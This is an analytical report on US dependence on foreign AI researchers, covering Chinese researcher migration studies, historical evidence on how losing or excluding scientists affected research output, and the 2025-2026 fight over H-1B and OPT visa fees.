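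Foreign training also has more influence than the headline share implies. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on every paper had purely Chinese careers. In the 2026 update, the 80 authors with any American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, though a few merged records could inflate that average a good deal.

### Whether the findings conflict

Zegart and Johnston write that most DeepSeek researchers did not train in the United States, and that those who did "are not retained". Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 percent of a similar group were retained. Both findings can be right for their own samples, because a sample of a Chinese company's authors will mostly be people who live in China.

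Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States. Nine hundred stay, 100 go home, and 30 of those join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's authors would count those 30 but none of the 900 who stayed, so the DeepSeek studies can't be used to estimate how likely a Chinese researcher is to leave America. They are good evidence that China can staff a leading lab largely without American training, and that researchers who do go home can find serious work there.

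The AI Index and the Carnegie studies also conflict less than their headlines do. If Zeki's series leaves out moves from China, its net flow could collapse while the Chinese presence in American AI held steady or even grew. To contradict each other, two sources would have to measure the same people over the same years, and so far none seem to. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) comes closer to measuring current flows, since it maps movements of AI workers in many countries between April 2024 and September 2025. It raises the possibility that American policy changes, particularly on visas, are pushing both foreigners and Americans elsewhere.

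All of these studies describe decisions people made some time ago. A doctoral student who presented a paper in December 2025 may have chosen an American university in 2020. IANS reports that experts say the effects of recent visa restrictions and research funding cuts may not yet be visible. The American visa changes of 2025 and 2026 could have badly reduced the next generation of arrivals without the drop showing up in anything published so far.

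This delay weakens the argument that dependence on foreign talent restrains Washington. If the 2019 group is typical, the United States could alienate every Chinese researcher who has not yet come and still have almost 90 percent of those it has now five years later. An official who expected automated AI research to arrive within those five years might accept that loss. But this calculation leaves out growth, and a lab that wants to double its research staff needs new arrivals.

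### Why researchers leave or stay away

Falling arrivals are evidence of lost goodwill only if people have become less willing to come. Ma and Yang give two reasons why more Chinese researchers remain in China. Graduates can now find jobs in the Chinese AI industry more easily, and visa restrictions have made it harder for them to enter the United States, especially as graduate students in science and engineering. Neither reason requires anyone to think worse of America, and students who were refused visas had still wanted to come.

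Some evidence also suggests resentment. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how, from 2018, long delays in visa renewals and talk of banning Chinese students left many researchers unsure whether they could finish their degrees. American prosecutors indicted a number of Chinese researchers, and many of the cases collapsed. Several engineers and researchers described customs officials confiscating and searching electronic devices. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent reported feeling racially profiled by the US government.

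These grievances all concern how the government treated Chinese people in the United States. They support the narrow version of the argument, which is that a country has to treat foreign researchers decently if it wants them. They don't show that researchers would leave over American policy towards China itself, such as a trade war or a military threat. And nearly nine in ten of the 2019 group stayed through the whole period.

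The closest case to a political departure is that of Yao Shunyu, a physicist who left Anthropic in 2025 after less than a year. (A different Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent.) In September 2025, Anthropic tightened its ban on Chinese-owned customers and called China an adversarial nation. Yao wrote on his blog the next month that his disagreement with the company's statements about China accounted for about 40 percent of his decision to leave.

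Yao objected to how an American institution talked about his home country, which is the kind of reaction the wider version of the argument depends on. But he objected to one company, Anthropic, and left it for Google DeepMind, so he stayed in the American AI industry. A researcher who is angry with one lab can choose from several others in the same country. This protects the United States from much of the harm that such ill feeling would do to a country with only one frontier lab.

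Yang Zhilin's reasons were different. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, after only four years, that Apple wanted to hire him, and that he could have taken postdoctoral posts at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled him saying he would regret it for the rest of his life if he didn't at least try to start a company. The article gives ambition as his motive and doesn't mention mistreatment. It has him returning to China after the doctorate, while Sheehan and Zhuang date his return to 2023, the year he founded Moonshot.

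Moonshot has since raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi K3 model of July 2026 ranked alongside flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Yang might still have gone if American officials had been more welcoming in 2019. They could perhaps have made it easier for him to found the company in California, but they have little control over the appeal of a home market with plenty of capital and engineers. Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the United States, but that by 2025 there were many opportunities to do it in China.

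### How China recruits researchers and limits their travel

China's government has tried to recruit foreigners as well as bring its own people back. According to the New York Times story, over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants. The 30 to 1 ratio suggests that few American-educated researchers have taken up the offer so far, though the visa is so new that its effect would barely show in data from 2025.

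Efforts to recruit Chinese researchers from abroad start from a stronger position. KrASIA found ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou among the Chinese companies at the NeurIPS conference looking for people willing to return. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) describes a growing number of AI researchers going back. American policy has helped the recruiters. Yu Xie, a Princeton sociologist who visited Chinese universities in 2025, told CNN, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that the universities saw the changes in the United States as "a gift from Trump". He expected new and stronger research programmes across China. However, the universities' hopes don't show how many people have moved.

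Beijing also discourages some of its AI specialists from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, though they had not banned such trips. Officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain them and use them as bargaining chips, as officials believed it had done with a Huawei executive arrested in Canada in 2018. The Information reported the same month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

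The United States could ease the fear of detention by credibly promising not to arrest visiting scientists, and more of them might then visit. The worry about secrets would remain, and it is likely to grow as Chinese labs have more worth hiding. If it does, China may restrict the movement of its best researchers whatever the United States does.

In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, predicts that elite researchers and founders may still have the networks to cross borders under controls of this kind. Students, mid-career engineers and first-time founders would find it harder. Li expects the main loss to be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people carry with them and rarely write down. American labs could end up short of 25-year-olds who might have become senior researchers in the 2030s.

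In 1960 the Soviet Union recalled its experts from China, where they were on assignment for the Soviet government. Beijing has attempted nothing similar with the Chinese researchers already at American labs, who went by choice and work for private employers.

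## What happened to research when countries shut out or lost foreign scientists

Migration studies show who comes and who leaves, but not how much research a country loses when foreign scientists stay away. Comparing places with many immigrants to places with few doesn't show this either, because scientists tend to move to where research is already going well. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) reports mixed results from such comparisons in the United States. One study of states suggested that college-educated immigrants lead native-born Americans to patent more, while a study of cities found no significant effect.

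Natural experiments avoid the problem as long as the outside event they rely on had nothing to do with how the research was going. The researcher measures the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose a country expels its foreign physicists but keeps its foreign chemists. Its physicists go from 100 papers a year to 90, while its chemists go from 100 to 120. Physics produces 10 fewer papers a year than before, but if it would otherwise have grown as fast as chemistry, the expulsion reduced its output by 30. Nobody can observe whether it would have, so the best available check is whether the two subjects grew at the same pace before the expulsion.

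### German chemists who fled to the United States

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and in 1938 it did the same in Austria. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those 93 later worked in the United States.

To estimate what American chemistry gained from the émigrés, Moser and colleagues sorted American patents from 1920 to 1970 by the patent office's technology classes. At least one émigré held a patent in 60 classes, while another 106 had patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés. The team then counted the patents of American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

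| Patents by US inventors, per class and year | Before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| Classes with patents by other German chemists only | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The first group's patent count grew by 107.8 more than the second's. Adjusting for other differences, such as the age of each technology, reduced the gap to 75.4 patents, or 31 percent of the average in the comparison classes.

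The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so the team also looked at the classes in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they were unlikely to be choosing fields for their prospects in America. This raised the estimate to 71 percent. One possible reason for the increase is that American prejudice kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

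These are very large effects for so few people. An extra 75 patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year, though somewhat fewer inventions, since many patents belong to more than one class. The émigrés' own patents peaked at roughly ten a year. The 26 professors are unlikely to have caused all of the difference. Less senior German chemists, whom the main count leaves out, worked in the same fields, so the figure probably reflects a larger group of refugees. Many of the yearly estimates are also no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each class's earlier trend.

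Most of the growth came from Americans who took up these fields after the émigrés arrived, and most of these Americans had never before patented in any of the 166 classes. American inventors already working in these fields did not become more productive.

### What German universities lost

The same dismissals also show what happened to the places the scientists left. Most of them were German, but a department that loses a sixth of its chemists has much the same problem wherever they were born.

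*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compared Nazi Germany's dismissals of scientists with the bombing of German universities in the Second World War. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output typically varies), and output stayed down in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. Dismissing a star scientist did much more damage than the average dismissal.

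Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938. He found no effect on the work of those who stayed, even when they had lost very good colleagues. According to the émigré study, which draws on his other work, the lasting decline came from weaker hiring afterwards, and doctoral students also suffered from the dismissals. The universities were vulnerable as well as sensitive, in Keohane and Nye's terms, because they could fill the empty posts but not with people as good.

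### The American quotas of the 1920s

In 1921 and 1924 Congress limited immigration by nationality, mainly to keep out unskilled migrants from Eastern and Southern Europe. The 1924 act set each country's yearly quota at 2 percent of the number of its natives counted in the 1890 US census, taken before most migrants from those regions had arrived. Professors and students were exempt.

*Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) used the biographies of about 82,000 American scientists to estimate that, without the quotas, 1,164 more scientists would have come by 1956, or about 38 for each year of the quotas. The estimate assumes that arrivals from Eastern and Southern Europe would otherwise have kept pace with arrivals from Northern and Western Europe. An earlier version, *Immigration, Science and Invention* (Moser and San, 2019), put the number at 1,170.

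An estimated 670 scientists who would have come as students and 122 who would have come as professors stayed away, although the law would have admitted them. The most likely explanation is that they didn't want to move to a country that had just declared their nationality undesirable. Another obstacle was that students who hoped to stay and work in industry would not have been exempt. Few scientists already in the country left. Of the 121 from Eastern and Southern Europe in a 1921 directory, 95 percent stayed for the rest of their lives, a slightly higher share than among their colleagues from Northern and Western Europe.

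To measure the quotas' effect on invention, Moser and colleagues compared 332 fields of physical science in which researchers in Eastern and Southern Europe had been active with 314 in which they had not. After 1924, American scientists' patents in the affected fields fell about 30 percent behind those in the other fields. Patents in the affected fields still rose, from 165 a year to 847, but those in the other fields rose from 188 to 1,784. No such gap opened among scientists in Canada, which had not copied the quotas, so a lack of new ideas in the affected fields does not explain the American gap.

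The absent scientists' own inventions would account for only about 1,300 of the roughly 21,700 missing patents. Most of the rest are patents that native-born Americans did not produce, perhaps because they had fewer good people to work with. In 1954, for example, the United States refused to let the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős back in, and he could not return until 1963. Among his most frequent collaborators, American scientists made up 60 percent of those he first worked with before the refusal, but 24 percent of those he met during his exclusion.

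The study estimates that 568 physical scientists were missing, which implies a loss of about 38 patents per missing scientist, only two of which would have been that scientist's own. A ratio this large is a reason to consider other explanations. Some Americans who would have worked in the affected fields may have moved to the comparison fields instead, which would widen the gap between the two groups of fields without reducing the country's total output.

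The quotas also kept out factory workers. Davison, Doran and Yoon (2025) found in *Labor and Invention as Complements* that counties and inventors exposed to fewer low-skilled immigrants applied for fewer patents, and that firms with large workplaces cut back most. If the affected research fields served industries that relied on this labour, the missing workers could explain part of the gap. The Canadian comparison can't rule this out, because Canada restricted neither group.

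In a more recent *American Economic Review* paper cited by O'Brien, Shai Bernstein and his co-authors credit immigrants with a third of American innovation between 1990 and 2016. They too attribute most of that contribution to immigrants' effect on others, in this case native-born colleagues who became more productive. They measured this effect by following the collaborators of inventors who died young. The estimate does not mean that innovation would have been a third lower without immigration, since Americans would have filled some of the immigrants' jobs.

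### Soviet mathematicians and visa lotteries

George Borjas and Kirk Doran found a much less favourable result in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Soviet mathematicians had worked largely cut off from the West and concentrated on different topics, so when many emigrated after 1992, Americans in some fields suddenly had strong new competitors, while those in other fields had hardly any.

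After Soviet mathematicians arrived, the Americans whose work overlapped most with theirs published less. These Americans became more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' papers made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the total output of American mathematics grew much. Moser, Voena and Waldinger suggest that the two groups were competing for journal space and other resources that were fixed in the short run.

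This conflicts less than it seems to with the study of émigré chemists. Borjas and Doran concentrated on established mathematicians, and American chemists already working in the émigrés' fields did not gain either. The difference is that chemistry attracted many new inventors. A chemical company could hire more of them if it expected to profit from their work, whereas most research mathematicians needed one of a limited number of university posts.

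Doran then studied the H-1B visa with Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen in *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022). In the years they studied, the government accepted applications until the visas ran out, and a computer picked winners at random from those that arrived on the last day. Only luck separated the firms that won from those that lost, which makes this a cleaner experiment than any comparison of research fields. Winning an extra visa had at most a modest effect on a firm's patents, and the new worker largely replaced someone else the firm would have employed.

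The finding is good evidence about the typical H-1B hire, but not about research scientists in particular. Most of these visas go to people in computing jobs, who may be very useful to a firm without inventing anything it would patent. The comparison also leaves out a worker's effects on people at other companies, and the American Economic Review estimate suggests that much of an immigrant's contribution comes from effects on other people.

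### Firms that hired abroad instead

A large firm that can't get a visa for someone may be able to employ that person, or someone similar, in another country. In 2004 the yearly cap on new H-1Bs fell from 195,000 to 65,000. *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Glennon 2020) compared American multinationals that had relied heavily on the visa in 2001 with those that had not applied for any. After the cut, employment at the heavy users' foreign offices grew 27 percent more than at the other firms'. The growth was concentrated in Canada, India and China, and firms that spent heavily on research responded most strongly. Heavy users were also 6 percent more likely to start doing research in a country where they had done none before.

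Before the cut, foreign employment at firms that depend on the H-1B had grown no faster than at other firms. This is evidence against the possibility that these firms, which are often technology companies, were expanding abroad anyway. In a second test, Glennon used the lotteries of 2007 and 2008 and found that firms with more unfilled visas for their size grew more abroad. *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts the increase at about 0.3 foreign jobs for each unfilled visa. Glennon later raised the figure to 0.4. More than half of the jobs therefore did not reappear in the same company's foreign offices.

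Hiring abroad may help explain why firms that won the visa lottery patented little more than firms that lost. If a firm loses the lottery and hires an engineer in Vancouver instead, it may patent about as much as if it had won, even though the engineer's work is valuable. The visa would matter little to the firm, but the United States would still lose whatever the engineer might have taught people nearby or contributed to a later employer.

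Glennon's data cover only multinationals. A start-up with one office in San Francisco can't respond in this way unless it first sets up a company abroad. The largest AI companies can, and Google DeepMind already has its headquarters in London. Some of the researchers shut out by an American visa ban would still work for these companies, but in other countries. A government that cared mainly about its companies' lead might accept that, though it would have less control over research done abroad.

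### Scarce people and fixed numbers of posts

Much of the disagreement among these studies comes from differences in how good the migrants were compared with the people who would otherwise have had their jobs, and in whether the number of jobs could grow. Suppose 100 Americans each write one paper a year, and ten foreigners arrive who each write 1.2. If there are only 100 jobs, the foreigners displace ten Americans, and output rises from 100 papers to 102. If employers create ten new jobs, it rises to 112. Shutting the foreigners out would reduce output by about 2 percent in the first case and 11 percent in the second.

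If each foreigner instead writes five papers, output reaches 140 papers even with the number of posts fixed, and shutting foreigners out would reduce it by 29 percent. The example leaves out effects on colleagues and students, which could raise or lower all of these figures.

The German professors were probably scarce in this sense, while most H-1B workers are closer to the first case. The Soviet mathematicians are harder to place, because many were excellent but joined a profession with few openings. The studies also cover very different lengths of time. The lottery comparison follows firms for a few years, which is too short for a gifted immigrant to train a generation of students.

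### The China Initiative

All of these cases involved a purge, a legal limit or a collapsing state. The China Initiative, which the US Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022, is closer to the situation of Chinese researchers in American AI today. It officially targeted espionage and trade secret theft, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding ties to Chinese institutions. It barred no one from American research, so it could affect scientists who were not charged mainly by frightening them or making them give up collaborations.

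In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues studied investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. They compared more than 100,000 scientists in the United States, some with collaborators in China and others with collaborators elsewhere abroad. After the investigations began in 2018, those with collaborators in China became less productive than the others, and the gap was larger when papers were weighted by their influence.

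Robert Flynn, Glennon and two co-authors studied a wider range of subjects in *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024). Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who entered became 4 percent less likely to stay in the country afterwards. The researchers also estimated that anti-Chinese feeling lowered the productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States by 2 to 6 percent.

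Neither study can separate the China Initiative from everything else that worsened relations in those years, including the trade war and stricter visa checks. The pandemic also complicates the medical study, whose data run to 2021, because China's long border closure made it harder to work with colleagues there than in most other countries. Even so, newcomers reacted much more than people who had already arrived, as they had in the 1920s. The loss of a few percent among scientists who stayed is real but far smaller than the estimated effects of the German dismissals or the quotas.

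### How quickly a frontier lab would feel the loss

The quickest effect in the peacetime cases was hiring abroad, which Glennon detected in 2005, a year after the visa cap fell. Losses of research took longer to appear. In the main comparison for the 1920s quotas, the gap in patents became statistically clear only in 1930 to 1932, at least six years after the 1924 act, and was widest in 1948 to 1950. The American gains from the émigré chemists were largest in the 1950s and early 1960s. Some of the delay in those gains is administrative, because the émigré study dates patents by when the government issued them, on average 3.3 years after the application. The quota study uses application dates, so the delay it found must have come from the research itself.

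Research can decline much faster when scientists already at work have to stop or leave. Early in the war, Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists were publishing about 10 percent fewer papers. Roughly 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were publishing from foreign institutions. Emigration explains only part of the decline, because the war had also damaged 22 percent of the top universities.

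Frontier labs resemble the cases with large losses in some ways. They compete for a small number of exceptional people, and, judging by the 483 contributors credited on GPT-5, their research staffs are small enough for a few departures to matter. While the labs are expanding, hiring a foreign researcher doesn't have to mean hiring one fewer American. If the labs had to replace their best foreign researchers with weaker ones, the German experience suggests that the damage could continue even after the positions were filled.

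On the other hand, the labs' research depends on computing power far more than chemistry in the 1930s depended on laboratory equipment, so Waldinger's finding that people mattered more than buildings may not hold for them. If a lab's researchers are queuing for a fixed supply of computing power, those who left would free up some for the rest, much as fewer Soviet mathematicians would have left more journal space for Americans. The lab's output would then fall by a smaller percentage than its headcount. The freed computing power would help least if the people who left were the best at choosing which experiments to run.

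AI research also moves faster than chemistry did, so a lab would probably notice a shortage of new recruits sooner than the 1920s figures imply. It might still take several years, so an official who expects automated AI research soon could accept the loss of newcomers. If the government drove out researchers already at work, the harm would come without that delay, as it did in the German departments, where output fell in the short run and did not recover.

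## The American fight over skilled visas in 2025 and 2026

Since September 2025 the Trump administration has imposed or proposed charges and checks on the visas that most foreign researchers use. Claim 3 is that a government that needs these researchers will be careful to keep their goodwill. If that is right, some of that care should show in whom the administration charged, whom it exempted and why. AI researchers are a small minority of the people affected, and the official reasons mostly concern wages, fraud and American jobs.

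| Measure | Whom it affects | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 H-1B fee | New hires from abroad | Extended to September 2027, but courts have blocked it |
| $103,265 H-1B fee | All new hires under the yearly cap | Proposal |
| OPT charges of $70,000 and $30,000 | Foreign graduates, through their universities | Proposal |
| Wage-weighted H-1B draw | All candidates under the cap | Final rule |
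| Proclamation 10043 | Some Chinese graduate students and researchers | No end date |
| Green-card limits by country of birth | Mainly people born in India and China | Set by Congress |

### The $100,000 fee

On September 19, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that required employers to pay $100,000 with certain new H-1B petitions. Government fees for a petition had previously ranged from $960 to $7,595, according to SHRM, an association of human resources managers.

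The fee applied mainly to people who were still abroad. It did not apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). This exemption mattered a great deal to AI labs, since their foreign researchers usually arrive as students. A lab owed no fee for hiring a new Chinese PhD from Stanford, but it owed $100,000 for hiring the same person from a university in Zurich, unless the recruit qualified for an O-1 visa, which the fee did not cover.

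The immigration service reported in March 2026 that it had received only 85 payments of the $100,000 fee, a total of $8.5 million. Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had talked of raising $100 billion or more, according to *Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge* (Mekelburg, 2025). Even if all 85,000 visas under the cap had carried the fee, it would have raised only $8.5 billion a year.

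SHRM attributes the low number to most petitions being exempt. Employers also stopped filing petitions that were not exempt. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Shen (2026) puts the fall in initial petitions for workers abroad at more than 90 percent. Some employers may have used another visa or waited for the courts, so not all of these hires were necessarily lost.

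A recruiter quoted by Mekelburg expected firms to pay the fee for "superstars" and look for everyone else in the United States. She thought that firms with foreign offices could hire there instead, as Glennon found they did after the cap fell in 2004, and that small firms would suffer most. If she was right, start-ups might have to give up on promising researchers from abroad, though frontier labs could still hire famous ones.

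### The court cases

Three groups sued. The Chamber of Commerce got the first ruling and lost. In December 2025, Judge Beryl Howell in Washington found that Congress had given the president broad authority to restrict entry, and that he could use it to address what he saw as a problem of economic and national security.

On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Boston reached the opposite conclusion in a case brought by 20 states. He ruled that the payment was a tax, regardless of what the government called it, and that Congress had never authorised the president to levy one. He drew on the Supreme Court's February decision striking down Trump's tariffs. Sorokin threw out the fee nationwide but declined to add a permanent injunction because he thought it unnecessary, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026).

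The government appealed and asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to put the ruling on hold during the appeal. The court refused on July 24. The three judges said the administration had not shown it was likely to win, but they did not decide the appeal itself.

The proclamation would have expired on September 21, 2026. A few days earlier, Trump extended it for another year, although the government could not collect the fee. On September 30, Judge Haywood Gilliam in California also blocked the fee, in a case brought by unions, employers and nonprofits. He ruled on narrower grounds, finding that the agencies had skipped the required rule-making procedures (Ramesh, 2026, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*).

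The government has appealed that order too, and a hearing on whether to pause the California case is due on January 14, 2027, according to IANS's *H-1B $100,000 fee case* (2026). The Chamber's appeal against Howell's ruling was still pending in October. Judges in Washington and Boston have disagreed, and lawyers expect the Supreme Court to settle the dispute.

### A permanent fee and a charge on universities

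In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a similar fee on a different legal basis. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, including those for people with American graduate degrees. DHS relied on a law that lets it recover the cost of immigration services, and it counted costs at the Justice, State and Labor departments as well as its own. KSL's *Trump administration moves to impose more than $100,000 fee* described the proposal as an attempt to codify the fee that the courts had blocked.

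The new version would reach many more AI researchers, because it would cover students already in the country. The largest labs could afford it. At this rate, Anthropic's 219 H-1B approvals over six years would have cost $22.6 million, or about 0.14 percent of the $16.29 billion in revenue that Rahman reports for the first half of 2026. A start-up with a dozen employees and no revenue would find it much harder to pay for even one approval.

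The second proposal, in October, would charge universities for their students' work permits under OPT. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) would set the fee at $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. A science or engineering graduate who used all three years would cost the university $100,000, and moving that person to an H-1B would then cost the employer $103,265. Together they would pay just over $203,000 to keep one graduate in the country for up to nine years, or about $22,600 a year if the graduate stayed all nine.

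The yearly cost is small beside a frontier researcher's pay, but the university has little reason to pay its part. Shen cites research finding that universities net about $13,700 a year on an international master's student, so a two-year degree would bring in roughly a quarter of the $100,000 charge. Doctoral students in computer science often pay no tuition, so the university would spend that money to send a graduate to a private company. The lab could offer to reimburse it, but Shen complains that DHS has identified no way for universities to recover the money from employers.

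DHS says it wants to reduce fraud and protect American workers. Its investigators found more than 10,000 people on OPT working for "highly suspect employers", some of which listed a residential address as the workplace of hundreds of students. The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) argues that these people are about 3 percent of participants, that DHS has not concluded that every case is fraud, and that the department could bar suspect employers instead. DHS set the charge to match the H-1B fee so that employers could not use OPT to avoid that fee, so fraud does not explain the size of the charge. The department also expects universities to recommend "only the most promising students".

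How many researchers the United States would lose is very uncertain. The Institute for Progress cites an economics paper's estimate that participation would fall by 23 to 99 percent, depending on who ended up paying. In the institute's own survey, science and engineering students said they would be 40 to 82 percent less likely to try to stay. Respondents may exaggerate their reaction to a hypothetical charge they dislike, and the institute campaigns for more skilled immigration. Its estimate that the economy would be $362 billion a year smaller after ten years is an average of several scenarios and is no more reliable than those scenarios.

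DHS's forecast is hard to believe. According to Shen, every scenario in its analysis has OPT participation staying the same among science and engineering graduates and falling among other graduates. The department also plays down how much students rely on the programme by citing the share of F-1 students who took part in 2024, about 20 percent, which counts students who are years away from graduating. Among those who graduate, 54 percent use OPT, rising to 67 percent for PhDs.

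If officials believe their forecast, they are not knowingly giving up AI researchers. But they had already seen petitions for workers abroad collapse after a charge of the same size, and they don't explain why students would behave differently.

### Choosing H-1B workers by wage

A change to the H-1B lottery probably helps the labs. In December 2025 DHS announced that it would replace the random lottery with a draw that favours better-paid workers. The final rule, effective February 27, 2026, gives each candidate one to four entries, depending on how the offered wage compares with usual pay for the occupation and area. Frontier labs pay far more than the usual wage, so most of their candidates should get four entries. A start-up that pays largely in shares would gain less.

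The labs may also face less competition for H-1B visas. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) mentions a reported 92 percent fall in registrations by large IT outsourcing firms, which had long taken many of the visas. A lab's new PhD may therefore have a better chance of getting one than before the administration began its changes. The proposed $103,265 fee would add to the cost, but a lab that badly wanted the person might well pay it.

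### Rules that depend on nationality or birthplace

Trump signed Proclamation 10043 in May 2020. It bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Undergraduates are exempt. Biden kept the proclamation, which stays in force until a president ends it. It concerns AI labs more directly than any of the fees, because it can keep out a gifted engineer over where they earned their first degree, however much a lab is willing to pay.

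In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Two weeks later, after trade talks with Beijing, Trump announced that Chinese students could keep coming to American universities as part of a deal in which China would supply rare-earth minerals.

In the visa record, this is the closest the United States came to showing restraint towards a country that sends it researchers, but it wanted minerals and offered access for students in return. The episode suggests that dependence can restrain a great power when a rival government controls the supply and can cut it off quickly. China has no comparable control over the researchers already in California.

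The administration also froze work permits, green cards and other benefits for people from 39 countries under travel bans, including Iran. Many who were already in the United States lost their jobs and legal status. On June 5, 2026, a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the freeze, though the travel bans remained. The court found no rational connection between a few crimes and thousands of unrelated applicants.

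The green-card queues predate these measures. Congress normally limits people born in any one country to 7 percent of the employment-based green cards issued each year. With about 140,000 available, each country's limit is about 9,800, regardless of its population. Spouses and children count toward that total. Citizenship makes no difference, so a researcher born in Delhi who now has a Canadian passport waits in the Indian queue. At the end of 2025, the government was processing Indian-born applicants in the main advanced-degree category who had joined the queue in 2013. A faster category for outstanding researchers helps the labs' best-known staff more than their junior staff.

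The administration can't shorten the green card queues without Congress, but it can make them harder to join. Rahman reports that it suspended Microsoft, Adobe and several other technology companies from the labour certification programme, a step that many employers must complete before sponsoring a worker for a green card. It has also proposed ending the 60 days that foreign workers have to find a new job after losing one, and since 2025 it has told H-1B applicants to make their social media profiles public. According to Mekelburg, Google planned to sponsor more staff for green cards in 2026 to move them off the H-1B.

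### The political split

People who favour restriction argue that employers use skilled visas to avoid hiring Americans. In his proclamation, Trump accused employers of replacing American workers with "lower-paid, lower-skilled labor". A DHS spokesperson called OPT "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor" in Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reported that when Trump extended the fee, he also ordered more scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while using the visa.

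Some good evidence supports the argument that H-1B workers displace other workers. In the visa lottery study by Doran, Gelber and Isen, a firm that won an extra H-1B visa mostly employed that worker instead of someone else. The argument is less convincing for frontier research, where labs compete for a small number of very well-paid people. A restrictionist could reply that a lab paying such salaries can also afford the fee.

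Business groups and researchers who favour immigration answer that foreign graduates create opportunities for Americans. Shen accepts that abuse of OPT is serious but calls the proposed charge "a prohibitive tax". He cites a 2026 study that found the extra two years of OPT for science and engineering graduates increased the number of Americans taking degrees in those subjects. The Institute for Progress expects about 46,000 fewer Americans to enrol in bachelor's and master's programmes each year if the charge goes ahead, because foreign students' tuition helps pay for Americans' places. The Chamber has a financial interest in the dispute, since its members would pay some of the cost of these measures, but its evidence is relevant to the claim that foreign students take Americans' places.

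The successful opposition to the H-1B fee had little to do with AI. The states' lawsuit focused on health care and education. California Telegraph's *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000 H-1B fee* reports that Republican senator Lisa Murkowski welcomed the June ruling because rural schools in Alaska depend on foreign teachers, and that Republican congressman Mike Lawler welcomed it because hospitals are short of staff. Fordham objected to Copeland that the benefits of trade must have some way of influencing policymakers. Here the influence came from hospitals and schools, which exist in every congressional district, while the frontier labs are concentrated in a few cities.

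Trump has taken both sides of the H-1B debate. He has called the visa "a great program", and in a Fox News interview in November 2025 he said the country lacked people with certain talents and had to bring them in. But according to *Trump extends USD 100,000 H-1B visa payment requirement for another year* (Jacob, 2026), he has also repeatedly criticised the programme and pushed to make the fee permanent. These positions are compatible if he wants fewer foreign workers but is happy to have the most valuable ones at a high price.

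### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic had to describe the risks to its business before selling shares to the public. In its October 2026 filing, besides the general warning about recruitment, it said that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Companies list many remote risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that the government had planned any such action.

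Anthropic had some reason to worry. In February 2026, after it refused to drop restrictions on certain military uses of its AI, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms operating in adversary countries, and Anthropic sued.

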